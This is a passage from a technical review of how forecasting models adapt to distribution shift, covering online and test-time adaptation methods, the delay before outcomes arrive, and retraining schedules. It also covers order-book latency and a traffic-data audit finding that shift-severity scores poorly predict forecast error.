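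A model that forecasts one step at a time and feeds each forecast back in as input gets an outcome after every step. But Zhao and Shen (2024) point out in *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting* that such a model's errors accumulate over a long horizon.

They also measured how much more accurate a method appears when researchers ignore the delay. The official code for FSNet and OneNet, two well-known online learners, updates the model on the outcome of the forecast made one step earlier. With a horizon of 24 steps, that outcome includes 23 of the 24 values the model is about to forecast. The table gives mean squared errors for electricity transformer readings taken every 15 minutes.

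| Model | Outcome after one step (impossible in practice) | Outcome after 24 steps |
|---|---|---|
| FSNet | 0.584 | 0.763 |
| OneNet | 0.173 | 1.335 |
| PatchTST with ordinary gradient steps | 0.245 | 0.455 |

When models must realistically wait for the true values before training on them, OneNet drops from best to worst, and error rises by an average of 107% across all models and datasets. Zhao and Shen attribute this to drift during the delay, but some of the gap would exist without drift, because the impossible version with no delay trains on most of the values it is tested on.

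### Window length and noise

An update also needs enough data to tell a real change from noise. In the earlier example series, with a persistence of 0.9 and noise of 1, neighbouring values are so similar that 25 consecutive values carry about as much information about the mean as two independent readings. The table gives the typical (root mean squared) error when the mean is estimated from the latest n values, under stable conditions and 50 steps after the whole series shifts up by 4.

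| Values in window | Equivalent independent readings | Error, stable conditions | Error, 50 steps after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 6 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 22 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

A short training window works best just after a shift and worst the rest of the time, so the choice of length depends on how often shifts occur and how long they last. Gradient updates involve a similar tradeoff, because a high learning rate gives the latest examples more influence but also makes the model fit their noise.

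Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Batch Training for Streaming Time Series*, argue that updating a model on each new example alone can make forecasts worse when the example is noisy or unusual. To reduce this problem, they add similar past examples and train on the whole batch. They report mean squared errors up to 13.7% lower than those of earlier methods.

### Refreshing normalisation statistics

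Many networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which standardise the values inside the network using means and variances stored during training, then apply a learned scale and offset. The update that takes the least compute recalculates the means and variances from recent inputs, without needing outcomes or gradients. A slightly stronger update also tunes the scales and offsets.

*Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on daily data for the euro-dollar exchange rate and for SPY and QQQ, funds that track the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq-100. A convolutional network trained on data ending in 2016 predicted whether the next day's price would rise or fall. The test covered the pandemic year of 2020, the high inflation of 2021 to 2023, and the recovery of 2024 and 2025.

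The tuning used only the latest 64 input windows, without their outcomes. It made the network's predictions more confident, and more consistent when the inputs changed slightly. On days when the network was unusually uncertain, the method only refreshed the statistics. The table gives the share of days on which the network predicted the direction correctly.

| Update | SPY | QQQ | Euro-dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
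| None | 50.4% | 50.3% | 51.6% |
| Refreshed statistics | 49.8% | 52.5% | 52.0% |
| Tuned scales and offsets | 51.2% | 46.3% | 51.6% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that refreshing the statistics is a robust default in markets and that stronger adaptation can hurt. The test covers about 1,500 trading days, so each percentage has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, and most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The clearest result is the harm from tuning on QQQ.

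The paper's main evidence for refreshing the model is a statistical test on forecast losses, which favours refreshing over no update on both SPY and QQQ. The paper also reports that refreshing did better on the exchange rate, but the test statistic is +4.35, and under the paper's own sign convention a positive value means that refreshing did worse. The case for refreshing therefore depends on results from two closely related stock funds.

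Tuning did significantly worse than no update on the same loss test for SPY, even though it got the direction right most often. Overconfidence could explain this. If the true chance of a rise is 52%, forecasts of 52% and 70% both predict a rise, but the first has an average logarithmic loss of 0.692 and the second 0.763. Rewarding confidence makes sense when a network is usually right, as in image recognition, but daily price direction is close to a coin toss.

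### Tuning parameters inside the network

Updating a model on observed outcomes avoids the problem of unfounded confidence, but changing the inner layers can still make forecasts less accurate. In *Battling the Non-stationarity in Time Series Forecasting via Test-time Adaptation*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) updated different parts of an iTransformer while it forecast hourly data from electricity transformers 720 steps ahead. The frozen model had a mean squared error of 0.786. Tuning only the normalisation layers reduced the error to 0.776, but tuning the encoder raised it to 0.840 and tuning everything raised it to 0.832. A correction module outside the network reduced it to 0.704. They argue that inner updates overwrite what the network learned from its much longer training history.

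Huang and colleagues got a similar result with their own correction module, which has a gate that can restore the frozen model's forecast. As well as using the module, they tried updating part of the original network, either its last layer or a set of small matrices added to its layers (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA). On weekly flu data from the COVID-19 period, the mean squared error was 2.6 with the network frozen, 6.9 with the last layer updated and 9.4 with LoRA.

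However, their main tests assume that outcomes arrive after one step, although they stress that the real delay is the whole forecast horizon. If a step means one reading, the updates use future values.

A pretrained forecaster can also learn from outcomes that arrived long ago. *SWIFT* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) searches a series' own history for stretches that resemble the current window, and uses what followed each stretch to tune LoRA matrices just before forecasting. It then blends the tuned model's forecast with the original one to limit the damage from a bad update. Across four pretrained models and six datasets, one measure of error fell by an average of 6.4% and another by 4.8%. The method needs no new outcomes, but the history must contain a similar episode, which for an order book would mean an earlier shock.

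### TAFAS and partly observed outcomes

The correction module that Kim and colleagues tested is part of a method called TAFAS. It leaves the forecaster frozen and adds one small module before it and one after it. For each variable, the module after the forecaster computes

corrected forecast = ŷ + tanh(a) · (W · ŷ + b)

ŷ is the original forecast as a list of H numbers, W is an H-by-H matrix, b is a list of offsets and a controls the size of the correction. W and b start at zero, so the first forecasts pass through unchanged. The module before the forecaster does the same to the input window.

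TAFAS does not wait for a whole forecast to play out. It finds the strongest cycle in the input window and waits for one cycle of outcomes. Suppose the horizon is 100 steps and the cycle is 24:

1. The model makes 25 forecasts, at steps 1,000 to 1,024.
2. At step 1,024, the first 24 outcomes of the first forecast are available. TAFAS updates its modules on these, and on the latest older batch with complete outcomes.
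3. It recomputes all 25 forecasts and replaces the values for steps after 1,024.

The replacement in the last step has limited use in trading, because someone who bought shares on the forecast from step 1,000 can't go back and use the version from step 1,024. The errors Kim and colleagues report apparently include these revised values, so they may overstate how much the method helps when a forecast is first made.

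TAFAS lowered mean squared error in most of the paper's tests, and by more at longer horizons. For iTransformer, the average reduction was 5.0% at 336 steps and 5.8% at 720. For DLinear, it was 5.2% and 6.3%. On daily exchange rates, TAFAS raised DLinear's error slightly at 96 days, from 0.078 to 0.079, but lowered it at 336 days, from 0.321 to 0.280.

The method also improved the pretrained forecaster Chronos. On 15-minute transformer data, the error of one Chronos version fell by 45%, from 1.385 to 0.761. That is still about twice the error of a frozen DLinear model trained on that dataset (0.371).

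TAFAS also improved most models that already rescaled their inputs with RevIN or SAN. But it raised the error of iTransformer with Dish-TS on exchange rates by 31% to 66% across all four horizons, the most relevant exception for markets. Dish-TS predicts the future level of the series, so a poor level forecast may have combined badly with TAFAS's corrections, though the paper contains no analysis of this.

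### Frequency-aware calibration and fully matured outcomes

In *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that an update should use only batches of forecasts whose outcomes are all known, which they call matured. In the example, the first 24 outcomes are also part of the input window at step 1,024 by the time they arrive, so the model can make a new forecast from that window instead of revising the old one. Wang, Xu and colleagues found that the new forecast was generally more accurate than the revised one for the same future steps.

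This is a good argument against revising old forecasts but a weaker one against learning from partial outcomes. A live system could update its modules on partial outcomes and also make a new forecast. The comparison did not test that combination, because its new forecasts came from modules without the latest update.

With matured outcomes only, the first update from the example's batch of 25 forecasts comes 100 steps later than with TAFAS, because the last forecast runs to step 1,124. On hourly transformer data, the longer wait did little harm to accuracy. The original TAFAS had lower error than a matured-only version in 13 of 20 comparisons, but never by more than 2.5%.

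Those series change slowly, so the result is weak evidence about shocks that last minutes. A method may also have only partial outcomes to adapt with. Wang and colleagues left out 720-day exchange-rate forecasts because no batch's full outcomes would be known before the test data ended. TAFAS reduced a linear model's error at that horizon from 0.836 to 0.583, presumably using only partial outcomes.

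Their own method, frequency-aware calibration (FAC), keeps the two modules but replaces the large matrices. It uses a Fourier transform to split the window or forecast into cycles of different lengths. It rescales and shifts each cycle separately, adds a learned constant to each, and transforms the result back into a correction. Because FAC never mixes frequencies, it needs far fewer parameters.

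For seven variables, a window of 96 steps and a horizon of 96, TAFAS has

7 · (96² + 96² + 96 + 96 + 2) = 130,382 parameters

A series of 96 values has 49 frequencies. FAC learns four numbers for each frequency in each module, plus one gate per module, so it has

7 · (2 · 49 · 4 + 2) = 2,758 parameters

For a 40-column order book, with a window of 100 and 100-step forecasts of every column, the same formulas give about 808,000 and 16,400. FAC is not always faster, because the Fourier transforms take time.

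The next table gives mean squared errors for DLinear when all methods use only matured outcomes. PETSA is a variant of TAFAS with smaller matrices.

| Data | Steps ahead | Frozen | TAFAS | PETSA | FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer 1, hourly | 96 | 0.470 | 0.462 | 0.461 | 0.455 |
| Transformer 1, hourly | 720 | 0.712 | 0.693 | 0.694 | 0.689 |
| Transformer 2, hourly | 720 | 0.409 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.383 |
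| Transformer 1, 15 minutes | 96 | 0.372 | 0.350 | 0.354 | 0.347 |
| Exchange rates, daily | 336 | 0.328 | 0.305 | 0.315 | 0.299 |

FAC reduces the frozen model's error by 3% to 9% here, and TAFAS achieves most of that gain too. With PatchTST on the first transformer at 720 hours, TAFAS had the lower error, 0.681 compared with 0.710 for FAC. FAC also suits an order book sampled in event time less well, because a cycle that lasts a fixed number of seconds spans more events when trading speeds up.

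### Continuous online learning

An online learner keeps training the forecaster itself. FSNet is a convolutional network that tracks its recent gradients and uses them to adjust its filters quickly. OneNet combines two forecasters, one for patterns over time and one for relations between variables, and shifts weight towards whichever has recently been more accurate.

Zhao and Shen designed PROCEED to make up for the delay. After a normal update on the latest complete example, it compares that example with the current input window. A small network turns the difference into factors that scale the model's parameters for that forecast only. The network learns to do this from random pairs of examples in the training history. *Unmix Drift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) refines the comparison by splitting it into two learned components and then combining them.

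The table gives mean squared errors for forecasts 24 steps ahead on the 15-minute transformer data, with the realistic delay. The columns show results for three forecasting networks, the first of which (TCN) is convolutional.

| Update | TCN | PatchTST | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.770 | 0.549 | 0.603 |
| Ordinary gradient steps | 1.015 | 0.455 | 0.468 |
| OneNet | 1.335 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
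| PROCEED | 0.531 | 0.424 | 0.426 |
| Unmix Drift | 0.512 | 0.423 | 0.421 |

Ordinary gradient steps already provide much of the benefit for the two transformers. OneNet did worse than leaving them frozen on this dataset, and it beat ordinary gradient steps in only six of all 15 tests with PatchTST. It can also become unstable. In the flu tests by Huang and colleagues, a frozen convolutional network had a mean squared error of 38 at the shortest horizon during the COVID-19 period, compared with 81 for OneNet.

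These experiments give updating an advantage, because the frozen models train on only the first fifth of each series. Zhao and Shen report that PROCEED reduced error by an average of 21.9% relative to the frozen models. A company that trains on all its data up to the day of deployment should expect a smaller reduction.

Unmix Drift's lead over PROCEED is also uncertain. Li and colleagues report that Unmix Drift has a lower error in 44 of 45 settings. Their figures for the other shared baselines are identical to Zhao and Shen's, but their figures for PROCEED differ and are mostly higher. Unmix Drift has a lower error than PROCEED's originally published figures in 28 of the 45 settings.

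Both methods infer the adjustment from inputs alone, so until outcomes arrive, they cannot detect a change in how outcomes depend on inputs if the input distribution stays the same.

### Scheduled retraining

Full retraining can correct any part of the model. In QuantBench, Wang and colleagues compared retraining every three, six and twelve months with no retraining, on US stocks from 2021 to 2023. Retraining every three months consistently performed best, and no retraining performed worst. They plot the results as curves but don't give the size of the differences. The test covers only one three-year period, in which a yearly schedule produces three models.

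More frequent retraining takes more computation. It would also have helped little during a disturbance like that of April 2025, when Treasury spreads began to narrow again within about a week.

How often to retrain a model and how much history to train it on are separate choices. Sirignano and Cont's order-book networks performed best when trained on the longest history they tried. This suggests that the relation between the order book and the next price move changes more slowly than the signals in daily stock data, though nobody has compared the two directly.

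In *DDG-DA*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2022) keep a long history but change how much each part of it counts. In their stock-market test, they retrain a model every month from 2016 to 2020 (60 refits) on the previous two years of data. A separate network predicts what the coming month's data will look like and assigns sampling probabilities to the old data to match. They trained this network on the months from 2011 to 2015 to reduce the next-month error of models trained on the resampled data.

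The paper reports significant improvements on stock trends, electricity load and solar radiation. The method relies on drift that follows a pattern and, according to the paper, may not work if all the changes are sudden and random. The method can also reuse only conditions from the last two years.

*DoubleAdapt* (Zhao, Kong and Shen, 2023) reduces computation by updating the existing model on only the newest data, for example the past month. Zhao, Kong and Shen point out that full retraining gets slower as the history grows and usually sets aside the most recent data for validation. Their method uses a long sequence of past updates to learn both starting parameters that adapt well to a small new dataset and a transformation of the inputs and outcomes that makes the newest month more like the next one. For instance, if prices tend to overreact to good news and then fall back, the transformation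 can shrink the overreaction before the model learns from it.

Zhao and colleagues report better forecasts than full retraining, with much less computation. Their concern about holding out recent data for validation may matter less than it seems. Wang and colleagues held out the latest data to choose a model's settings, then retrained the model with those data included. The correlation between forecasts and returns went from 3.3% to 3.2%, well within the variation between runs.

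Both stock methods forecast the next day's return, so their outcomes arrive after a day. Most of the delay comes from the monthly schedule.

### Latency at order-book speed

The tests of TAFAS, FAC and the online learners all use readings at least ten minutes apart, so computing time hardly matters. It does matter on an order book, where events arrive much faster. The cryptocurrency data of Edward Manoharan and colleagues have 39 to 156 events per second, or one every 6 to 26 milliseconds.

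Li and colleagues timed three updating methods on transformers that forecast large multivariate datasets, using a graphics processor.

| Update | Forecast, milliseconds | Update, milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient step | 3.6 to 4.8 | 12.6 to 16.4 |
| PROCEED | 8.8 to 15.4 | 21.8 to 38.4 |
| Unmix Drift | 9.7 to 15.3 | 23.0 to 37.7 |

None of these could update on every event in the busiest market, but they don't need to. A trading system can train a copy of the model in the background and switch to it when it's ready, so updates don't delay forecasts. At 156 events per second, the outcomes of a 100-event forecast take 0.64 seconds to arrive, and a 16-millisecond update adds little to that.

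A smaller network would be even faster. In these timings, a gradient step takes about three times as long as a forecast. If the same ratio holds for MBOFormer, which takes half a millisecond per forecast on a laptop, an update would take about 1.5 milliseconds.

Some adaptation methods slow down the forecast itself. PROCEED and Unmix Drift adjust the model to each new input, so they cannot do that work in advance. Their forecasts take 1.8 to 3.5 times as long as those of a model that only takes gradient steps. SWIFT would be even slower, because it searches the history and tunes a large pretrained model before every forecast. Refreshed statistics, a small correction module or background gradient steps are more realistic for forecasts a few seconds ahead, because all of the learning can happen between forecasts.

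## Whether the measured size of a shift predicts the damage

Updating a deployed model takes effort and can make its forecasts worse, so operators want to know which shifts need a response. They can check the model's recent error only once outcomes are known, and in many fields outcomes arrive late or never. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), operators then rely on measures of how far the inputs have moved, even though these correlate only weakly with losses of accuracy. With a reliable measure, operators could detect a failure before outcomes are known and decide which of several shifts to investigate first.

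### Two severity scores

Suppose a stock's bid-ask spread is 1, 1, 2 and 2 ticks in four calm snapshots and 1, 2, 4 and 9 ticks in four stressed ones. The Wasserstein-1 distance between the two samples is the average difference between their values when both are sorted and paired in order. Here it is (0 + 1 + 2 + 7) / 4 = 2.5 ticks, the average distance the values would have to move to turn one sample into the other.

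The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic compares the share of values at or below each level, and equals the largest gap between the two samples.

| Spread of at most | Calm | Stressed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tick | 50% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 2 ticks | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 4 ticks | 100% | 75% | 0.25 |
| 9 ticks | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The statistic is 0.5. It would still be 0.5 if the widest spread were 90 ticks instead of 9, but the Wasserstein-1 distance would rise to 22.75 ticks. The Wasserstein-1 distance also equals the sum of the gaps at every whole tick. *OrderFlowDiT* (2026) uses this sum to compare forecast and actual order flow across the price levels of an order book.

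Neither score depends on the order of the values in time. If the persistence of the earlier example series falls from 0.9 to 0.5 while the noise rises from 1 to 1.99, the mean and standard deviation stay the same, so both scores are zero on a long sample. Yet the trained model's one-step RMSE rises from 1.00 to 2.19, compared with 1.99 for the best possible forecast. Conversely, a jump in the mean from 100 to 104 gives a Wasserstein-1 distance of 4, but a model that rescales each window by its own statistics loses no accuracy once the window contains only values from after the jump.

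### Nine shifts in road traffic

In November 2026, Bishi and colleagues published an audit of whether severity scores identify the shifts that harm pretrained forecasters. They ran Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5, without further training, on three traffic datasets. Sensors in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area record speed every five minutes, and sensors in San Diego count vehicles every 15 minutes. The models received the latest 512 readings from each sensor and forecast the next 12.

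For each dataset, the audit compared weekdays with weekends, peak hours with off-peak hours, and most of the sensors with a group from a separate area. The table gives the Wasserstein-1 distance and the change in mean absolute error. Distances are comparable only within a city because the units differ between cities.

| Shift | Distance | Chronos-2 | TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, weekends | 4.3 | −1.5% | −4.5% |
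| Los Angeles, off-peak | 6.8 | −28.3% | −35.5% |
| Los Angeles, separate area | 5.5 | +18.7% | +20.6% |
| Bay Area, weekends | 4.2 | −51.4% | −48.1% |
| Bay Area, off-peak | 7.4 | −52.9% | −54.7% |
| Bay Area, separate area | 3.5 | −19.9% | −20.1% |
| San Diego, weekends | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% |
| San Diego, off-peak | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |
| San Diego, separate area | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |

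Both models held or improved their accuracy in seven of the nine shifts. The count drops to six under some other ways of dividing San Diego's sensors into areas. Among the shifts over time, San Diego weekends caused the worst failure, although they have the lowest severity score in that dataset. The failure is clearer for Chronos-2, whose increase in error has a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 45%. The interval for TimesFM is −2% to 20%, so its accuracy may not have fallen.

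The rank correlation between severity and the change in error, averaged over the two models, was −0.47 (p = 0.20). With nine shifts, a correlation must be at least about 0.7 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level. The audit therefore found no reliable relation, and the negative correlation does not show that larger shifts do less harm. The correlation was −0.25 using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic and −0.41 using the difference in means, and neither was significant.

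The correlation is negative because the off-peak shifts have the highest score in every city but are easy to forecast. Without them, the Wasserstein-1 correlation calculated from the published results is about +0.14.

Bishi and colleagues registered five predictions before evaluating the shifts, but these concerned model rankings and a repair method, not the correlation with severity. The main finding about severity is therefore exploratory, although the team fixed the definitions of the shifts in advance. Of the five predictions, one partly held, two failed, and two went untested.

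### Why a large shift can be harmless

Bishi and colleagues attribute the result to the equivariance of forecasters that rescale each window. When the level or scale of the input changes, their forecasts change with it. The Wasserstein-1 distance mostly measures the change in level, which these models remove before forecasting.

Level and scale can't be the whole explanation. If they were, the score should work better on rescaled windows, but the correlation there was −0.56. Differences in how hard each period is to forecast seem to matter at least as much. A simple historical average, which does not rescale anything, was also more accurate off-peak than over the whole test period in all three cities. When Bishi and colleagues measured each model's accuracy relative to the historical average, the correlation with severity was +0.02.

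The choice of error measure also affects which shifts count as harmless. In San Diego, Chronos-2's absolute error fell by a third off-peak, but its error relative to the traffic flow rose by 63% because there were fewer vehicles.

Equivariance also doesn't explain why a shift with a low score did so much damage. The models' weekend failure in San Diego occurred almost entirely on Saturdays. Chronos-2's error rose by 67% on Saturdays and 2% on Sundays, while TimesFM's rose by 34% on Saturdays and fell by 10% on Sundays.

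The input window is a likely explanation. It covers 128 hours, so at noon on Saturday it goes back to early Monday and includes five weekdays but only one weekend morning. A model that continues the recent daily pattern will forecast weekday traffic. By noon on Sunday, the window includes all of Saturday. A window longer than a week would include the previous Saturday, but the audit tested only shorter windows. Cutting the window to 48 hours changed the weekend error by about 3%, and cutting it to 24 hours made both models worse.

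### Attempts to repair the weekend forecasts

Bishi and colleagues tried several fixes for the San Diego weekend forecasts, some of which used Graph WaveNet, a neural network that learns how sensors influence each other. The table gives the mean absolute error on weekends, in vehicles per 15 minutes.

| Model | Weekend error |
|---|---|
| Chronos-2, frozen | 26.14 |
| Chronos-2, with self-supervised adaptation | 27.80 |
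| TimesFM, frozen | 23.82 |
| Graph WaveNet, trained on all weekdays | 24.67 |
| Graph WaveNet, trained on weekdays with per-window rescaling | 27.85 |
| Graph WaveNet, small weekday sample | 29.27 |
| Graph WaveNet, small weekend sample | 15.60 |
| Graph WaveNet, small sample of all days | 15.35 |
| Model chosen by timestamp | 21.57 |

The self-supervised method added a small set of adjustable weights to Chronos-2 and updated them with one training step on each input window, without using future values. Bishi and colleagues learned the starting values of these weights from weekday data. The method cut the loss on held-out weekdays by 13.1% but raised it on weekends by 8.3%. It had apparently learned adjustments that suit weekdays but not weekends. Testing only on weekdays would have missed this failure.

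Rescaling each window in Graph WaveNet reduced the gap between weekday and weekend error from 43% to 26%. But weekend error rose, so weekday error must have risen by a larger proportion. A model can therefore lose relatively little accuracy under shift and still forecast poorly.

The three small training samples give the clearest result. They are the same size, so the amount of data cannot explain why the error nearly doubles when weekends are missing. The sample of all days works as well as the sample of weekends alone, although only about two sevenths of it should be weekend data. The network evidently needs some weekend examples, but they don't have to make up most of the training set.

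This experiment used a network that Bishi and colleagues trained themselves, so it does not show why the pretrained models failed. The training data of Chronos-2 and TimesFM are not public and may well include weekend traffic, possibly even these datasets. A model trained on a regime can still fail to identify it from its input window.

The method in the last row of the table needs no new training. Bishi and colleagues chose between the historical average, Chronos-2 and TimesFM by comparing their errors on validation data, separately for weekdays and weekends. This led them to use Chronos-2 for weekdays and the historical average for weekends, so the table's 21.57 is the historical average's weekend error. Over the whole test period, switching between the two gave an error of 20.46, against 21.70 for Chronos-2 alone. A Graph WaveNet trained on all the data had a lower error still, at 18.50.

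### Market shocks come without a timestamp

Choosing a model by timestamp works for weekends because the calendar shows when they start and past weekends are available for comparing the models. The start of an unannounced market shock isn't known in advance, and the records often contain no comparable episode. Roughly 29% of the training sample that worked in San Diego was weekend data, whereas an order-book dataset may contain a few minutes of extreme stress or none.

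Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, measured how much knowing the date of a shift helps. They trained transformers on short synthetic sequences in which the relation between inputs and outcomes changes abruptly. Transformers given the date in advance stopped using the old relation immediately. The others kept using it, and their errors at the change were almost ten times as high. Those given the date one step later caught up at once, but those never given it needed several more steps.

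Some market events, such as Federal Reserve policy announcements, have known dates. Dudley and colleagues gave a pretrained model the number of business days to or from the nearest announcement. This lowered its average error in forecasting the next day's S&P 500 index and federal funds rate.

An operator can at best detect an unscheduled shock, such as the tariff rumour of 7 April 2025, soon after it starts. The synthetic results suggest that fast detection would help even if the model's first forecasts fail. However, the transformers in those experiments had trained on thousands of abrupt changes, so they had already learned how to respond.

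### Higher correlations between separate datasets

In *Measuring Time-Series Dataset Similarity using Wasserstein Distance*, Chen, Mehra and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about severity scores. They trained two forecasting models, Lag-Llama and PatchTST, on each of 30 datasets and tested them on the others. The correlation between the distance between datasets and the model's error was above 0.60 for models trained on a traffic dataset or an electricity dataset, but negative for Lag-Llama trained on hourly Uber trips.

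Bishi and colleagues reconcile the two findings by noting that separate datasets differ greatly in level and scale, and these differences can make up most of the measured distance. Within one deployment, a model that rescales its windows removes such differences, so the distance is no longer related to the error.

This explanation is incomplete because Chen and colleagues scaled every dataset to between 0 and 1 before measuring distances, which removes much of the difference in units. They also used a different distance, which treats each dataset as a normal distribution over windows of 48 consecutive values and compares the means and covariances. The covariances reflect how strongly each value depends on earlier ones, so this distance would detect the fall in persistence that the simpler scores missed. The better result may come from this distance as much as from comparing separate datasets.

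*DISC* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with two of the same authors, found a weaker relation. It used 46 datasets and fine-tuned two pretrained models, Time-MoE and Lag-Llama, on one dataset before testing them on another, with and without further training on the target. Across these four settings, the Wasserstein distance correlated with the error at 0.45, 0.36, 0.52 and 0.01. No single distance measure was best in all four.

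Liu and colleagues then used transfers with known errors to learn a weighted combination of the distances. On new datasets, the combination's correlation with error averaged 0.60, compared with 0.54 for the best single distance in each setting, chosen with hindsight. A correlation of 0.60 still leaves almost two thirds of the variation in error unexplained. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the errors also partly reflect how hard each target dataset is to forecast.

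### Averages that hide failures

Measuring the error directly can also mislead if the average covers several regimes. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, tested two older versions of Chronos and one of Moirai on congestion-prone sensors from the same Los Angeles and Bay Area datasets. For Bay Area forecasts an hour ahead, the average error was about 3 miles per hour overall, but just over 1 when traffic flowed freely and about 11 during transitions between free flow and congestion. The overall average mostly reflects the easy periods because transitions are rare.

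The models' uncertainty estimates were also wrong during transitions. Their 90% prediction intervals should contain the actual speed nine times in ten, but in the worst case they contained it only 55% of the time. Wang and colleagues explain that when congestion may be about to start, traffic either stays near 65 miles per hour or drops to about 15, while the models centre their intervals in between. Widening the intervals in response to recent misses raised coverage by only about one percentage point. Mixing in speeds from each sensor's own history raised it to 71%.

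The 55% figure somewhat overstates the problem, because Wang and colleagues define a transition by the speeds that followed the forecast. Suppose traffic stays fast 95% of the time in a given situation. A correct 90% interval can then leave out the slow speeds, and it will miss every time traffic slows down. Selecting those cases afterwards makes even a perfect forecaster look overconfident. A fairer test would group forecasts by information available beforehand, such as current speed and time of day.

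### Severity scores for order books

The equivariance argument applies to any order-book forecaster that rescales its windows and restores the scale afterwards. If a share price drifts from $100 to $110, the Wasserstein-1 distance between the old and new prices is 1,000 one-cent ticks. If the spread widens from one tick to ten, the distance is nine ticks. Ranking shifts by raw distance would put the harmless drift far above the loss of liquidity. Measuring prices relative to the mid-price removes this particular problem.

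A network that scales its inputs by fixed statistics has no such protection, so the size of a shift may matter more for it. That would be consistent with the results of Cao and colleagues, who found that DeepLOB lost more accuracy after large shocks than after small ones in a simulated market. But two shock sizes are too few to validate a severity score, and no published audit appears to have compared such scores with forecast errors across many shifts in real order books. The traffic results cover two models and no financial data.

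Evidence from other fields favours estimating a model's error over measuring how unusual its inputs are. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) tested alarms for a model that estimates the state of radio channels. An alarm based on input drift went off in 38% of harmful windows and 31% of harmless ones, while one based on estimated error went off in 82% and 9% respectively. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) describes a shift in census income data that clearly changed the inputs but made a pretrained model more accurate.

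Order-book operators can measure the actual error within seconds. The traffic audit gives them a reason to compare it with the error of a trivial forecast, because on San Diego weekends both pretrained models were less accurate than the historical average even though the severity score was low.

A model's confidence may also help identify unreliable forecasts. Edward Manoharan and colleagues tested this on their cryptocurrency order books. For Bitcoin five seconds ahead, the share of flat labels was 70% in the training data and 27% in the test data. Despite this change, the classifier's accuracy rose from about 48% on all forecasts to 68% on the 10% it was most confident in. Across all seven cryptocurrencies, 68% prediction intervals contained 68.2% of outcomes, but for individual assets, coverage missed that target by almost five percentage points on average. The test lasted two weeks, and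 the team says a longer one covering several regimes is needed to establish robustness.
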